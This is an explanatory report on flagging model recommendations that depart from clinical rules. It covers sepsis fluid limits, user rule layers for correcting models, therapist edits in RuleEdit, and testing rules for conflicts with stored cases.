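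Many departures from the rules may also make little difference. For example, a model might recommend less fluid and an earlier start to vasopressors. An American trial of 1,563 patients compared this approach with giving more fluid, after patients had received some initial fluid. Within 90 days, 14.0% of the low-fluid group had died, compared with 14.9% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Sepsis*, a review from October 2026, says that giving the vasopressor norepinephrine early may control shock sooner, but nobody has established that it saves lives. Flagging this advice would take the doctor's time without identifying a clear mistake.

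Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma that doctors face even without flags. They can take the time to form their own opinion, in which case the model adds little, or they can accept its advice blindly. Good flags could ease the dilemma by showing which cases need the doctor's time. But if most flags mark advice that is better than the rule, they would make it worse, because doctors would spend the most time questioning the model's best advice.

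### Can rules mark limits instead?

One reply is that a rule can set the limits of acceptable treatment without specifying the best treatment, so the model can still choose within those limits. The four sepsis hazards described earlier work this way.

The table applies three rules to early fluid doses for a 70 kg patient. The first two use the guidelines' numbers. The third is an invented limit of 70 mL/kg, based on Araghi's conclusion that treatment plans cause harm when they give well over 50 to 70 mL/kg.

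| Rule | 1,000 mL | 2,500 mL | 5,500 mL |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 mL/kg (2,100 mL) | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| At most 30 mL/kg (2,100 mL) | No flag | Flag | Flag |
| At most 70 mL/kg (4,900 mL) | No flag | No flag | Flag |

The limit allows both of the disputed doses and catches the extreme one. This answers much of the objection, because a model could improve on current practice in many ways without recommending a dose near 70 mL/kg.

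Using limits means missing more errors. If 1,000 mL is right for this patient and the model recommends 2,500 mL, the limit doesn't produce a flag. Suppose limits flag only 10 of the 100 departures in the example, and 8 of those are harmful. Precision rises from 30% to 80%, but 22 of the 30 harmful departures go unflagged. The intensive-care simulation also suggested that the errors limits do catch are the ones doctors are most likely to notice themselves.

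Experts can disagree about limits too. A limit of 50 mL/kg would have flagged treatment that the World Health Organization's guideline allowed. The rule for one of the sepsis hazards, missing fluids, depends partly on central venous pressure. Araghi reports that this pressure barely predicts whether fluid will help the heart pump more blood (AUROC about 0.56). About half of unstable intensive-care patients wouldn't respond to fluid at any given moment, and Araghi argues that they shouldn't receive it. So "no fluids" may sometimes be right even when this rule flags it.

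An improvement could also lie outside the limits. In three large trials that compared lower and higher fluid doses, nearly all patients had already received a substantial amount of fluid before the comparison began, so the trials don't show whether giving very little from the start is safe. A model might recommend this and be right, but nobody has the evidence yet.

The wording of a flag can show whether a rule is based on evidence of harm or on a lack of evidence. "This dose has harmed patients in trials" gives a doctor a strong reason to reject the advice. If the flag instead reads "No trial has tested a dose this low," the doctor learns that the advice depends on the model alone. That statement remains true even if the model turns out to be right.

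### What can people do about a mismatch?

Rejecting the advice settles one case but doesn't change the rule or the model. If either is wrong, the same conflict will come up again with the next similar patient.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the advice | The rule suits this patient and the advice looks wrong | The model will repeat the error |
| Correct the rule | The advice is right and the rule would misjudge similar patients | The change affects everyone the rule covers |
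| Correct the model | The model keeps making the same error | It takes reliable correct answers, and retraining can spoil other results |
| Send the case for review | The evidence is mixed or the user can't judge it | The patient may not be able to wait |

If the model's advice is right only because the patient is unusual, the doctor can accept it and record an exception without changing the rule. But for the man who weighs 120 kg, the rule needs correcting because it will also be wrong for other patients with obesity.

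Retraining a model takes time, so researchers have looked for quicker ways to correct it. Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, put a layer of user rules on top of a model without retraining it. In their example, a bank approves loans for people over 30 who earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree. The bank then lowers the age limit to 26, but the model learned from old decisions and may still reject a 28-year-old. The correction works like this:

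1. A user changes "over 30" to "over 26" in the rule that explains the model's decisions.
2. A 28-year-old applies, and the software finds that the applicant meets the new rule but not the old one.
3. The software changes the age to 31 in a copy of the application and runs the model again.
4. If the model now approves the loan, the software returns that result, along with the user's rule and the change it made.

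If the model still rejects the application, the reason may be something other than age, such as a large debt. The bank can then treat its rule as a *soft constraint* and keep the model's second answer, which preserves the model's information about other risks. It can also treat the rule as a *hard constraint* and approve the loan anyway, which suits a legal requirement.

Daly and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets, with software simulating the user. Soft constraints improved accuracy between retrainings. When the researchers trained the model on only 2% of the data, hard constraints did much better, because so little data left the model too inaccurate for its second answer to be useful. They suggest that a growing performance gap between the two kinds of constraint could show when a model needs retraining. Developers could then build the rule into the training. But the simulated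 user's rules came from all the data, including the test cases, so real users would probably do less well.

### RuleEdit's editing phase

Lee and Teo let people make corrections of this kind. After the grading experiment, the same 21 participants tried to improve the system for particular patients. They could correct grades they disagreed with, choose different rules or move a rule's thresholds. The corrected grades went into later retraining, while the edited rules adjusted the network's output without changing the network.

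Before saving an edit, participants saw a preview of the expected change in performance. In one of the two conditions, the preview also included a map of the cases that placed movements close together if the network treated them as similar. The map showed how the cases and the centre of each grade would shift after the edit.

The researchers later measured how much the edits improved performance on data they had set aside. The figures are percentage-point changes from the original network.

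| | Performance figures only | Figures and map |
|---|---|---|
| **For the patient concerned** | | |
| All participants | +11.5 | +36.4 |
| Therapists | +11.2 | +33.9 |
| Novices | +11.9 | +38.9 |
| **Across patients** | | |
| All participants | +2.4 | −5.1 |
| Therapists | +5.6 | −3.0 |
| Novices | 0.0 | −6.5 |

The map was associated with much larger gains for the individual patient, but edits made with it lowered performance across patients. The difference between the two previews was statistically significant both times.

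An average gain of 36.4 points is possible only if the original network averaged 63.6% or less for these patients. Its usual F1 scores were above 80%, so participants were probably correcting unusually bad results. This fits the study design, in which participants worked on cases where they disagreed with the network or where it was wrong. For most other patients, the network's results have little room to improve and could get much worse.

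Lee and Teo also don't say whether the preview and the final score used the same data. If they did, participants could have adjusted their edits until the score rose, and the gains would look larger than they would be on new videos. The map isn't an independent check either, because the software used the edited grades to draw it, which tends to pull cases with the same grade together whether or not the edit is right.

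### Why didn't the fixes work for other patients?

Participants wrote each rule for one patient. Suppose a patient wears a neck brace that holds the head back, so the wrist stops 17 cm from the head even when the arm moves fully. The rule gives the top grade only up to 14 cm, so a therapist raises the limit to 18 cm, which corrects this patient's grades. But the new rule also gives the top grade to another patient whose wrist stops at 17 cm because of a weak shoulder.

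A more detailed preview could make this worse by helping people fit a rule more closely to one patient. That would explain why the edits made with the map worked best for that patient and worst for everyone else, but the study didn't test this.

The type of assessment also mattered. When the researchers retrained the network on corrected grades from all patients together, performance rose by 2.0 points for range of motion but fell by 14.9 for compensation. Lee and Teo point out that therapists have to judge compensation patient by patient, because leaning forward may be one person's normal posture and another's way of avoiding a painful arm movement.

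The average of those two changes is −6.46, the same figure reported for novices' edits across patients with the map. So the cross-patient results in the table may come at least partly from pooling corrected grades rather than from applying one patient's rules to another. Lee and Teo say the edited rules also transferred poorly, but give no separate figures for them.

### Who should be able to change a rule?

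These results support letting a therapist adjust a rule for one patient without changing it for others. Changes to a shared rule need more control, so a clinic could require a second expert to approve each one and record the reason, the date and the guideline behind it. Staff could then find every rule that needs review when a guideline changes. Lee and Teo studied people working alone and left team review for future research, so there is no evidence yet on how well such a process works. In their study, therapists' edits did better across patients than novices' edits, but Lee and Teo don't report a test of that difference.

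Before approving a change to a rule, the clinic can run the old and new versions on past cases. Only cases where the verdicts differ can show which version is better. If the wrist limit rises from 14 to 18 cm, a movement that stops at 8 cm passes under both versions, so it can't help the clinic choose between them.

People and software easily overlook that instructions can be read in more than one way. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) studied programs that language models write from incomplete instructions. Of the 600 sets of tests that language models wrote for such programs, 42.7% had no test that could tell two possible readings of the instructions apart. Mitsui's remedy is to write two versions of the program that differ on the disputed point, find an input that gives different results, and have a person choose the correct result. The software then stores that input and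 result as a permanent test.

Suppose a clinic has 500 past movements, and 40 of them stop between 14 and 18 cm. The old limit grades 26 of the 40 correctly, and the new one grades 14 correctly. If both limits are right on 400 of the other 460, switching to the new limit lowers overall accuracy only from 85.2% to 82.8%, but accuracy on those 40 falls from 65% to 35%. If 12 of the 14 movements that the new limit grades correctly belong to the patient with the neck brace, that patient needs an exception and the shared rule should stay as it is.

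Past cases are less useful for testing a rule when the right answer is in dispute. A record of sepsis treatment shows what dose a doctor gave and whether the patient survived, but not what would have happened with another dose. If the clinic treats past doses as correct, every rule that recommends a better dose will seem to make things worse. Running a new rule on past cases can still show which patients it would affect, and experts can then review those cases.

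### How can a clinic find conflicts between rules?

Daly and colleagues define two rules as conflicting if at least one case meets the conditions of both but gets a different answer from each. They also warn that editing a rule can create a conflict with another user's rule, although they kept conflicts out of their own experiments. When rules use the same variables, as the two 30 mL/kg rules do, software can search for a case where they conflict. Conflicts are harder to find when a language model interprets rules written in ordinary language.

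Mitsui found an example while testing twelve rules for writing programs. One rule required a program to preserve the type of number it receives, so a decimal should be treated as a decimal. Another required an error for invalid input, including input of the wrong type. Given only the first rule, two language models each wrote a program that correctly turned 3.5 into 29.75. Given all twelve, each wrote a program that rejected 3.5 as the wrong type.

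Mitsui then gave each model the text of the rules and asked which existing rules conflicted with the one about number types. Neither model found the conflict in any of five attempts. The conflict showed up as soon as the program ran on the recorded input of 3.5 and returned an error instead of 29.75.

The two rules look compatible and clash only because of how the models interpreted "wrong type". The same could happen in a clinic. Suppose one rule is to ignore implausible readings, and another is that a resting heart rate of 38 can be normal in an athlete. A language model might treat 38 as implausible and ignore it. Checking the rules against a stored case of a healthy athlete would reveal the problem even if nobody noticed it when reading them.

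This is only one pair of rules, and Mitsui doesn't claim that models usually miss such conflicts. When Mitsui wrote rules that deliberately opposed existing ones, one model found 9 of 11 conflicts and the other found 5. Comparing the text of rules can catch some conflicts before anyone runs a case, but the number depends heavily on the model.

Running stored cases has weaknesses too, since it reveals a conflict only if one of the cases triggers it, and a stored answer can be wrong. One of Mitsui's tests rejected correct programs because its expected answer came from a faulty program. If a language model applies the rules, one run per case may not be enough. In a second example, two rules seemed to be at fault after three runs per condition, but after nine runs, only removing the invalid-input rule fixed the problem every time.

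Mitsui also wanted to test re-running every stored case after each rule change, but conflicts were too rare in the experiments to measure the benefit. Two attempts to provoke conflicts each damaged 3 of 51 recorded decisions, and a third damaged none of 19. The programs were small and independent of one another, so these rates may not apply to a hospital where many rules cover the same patient.
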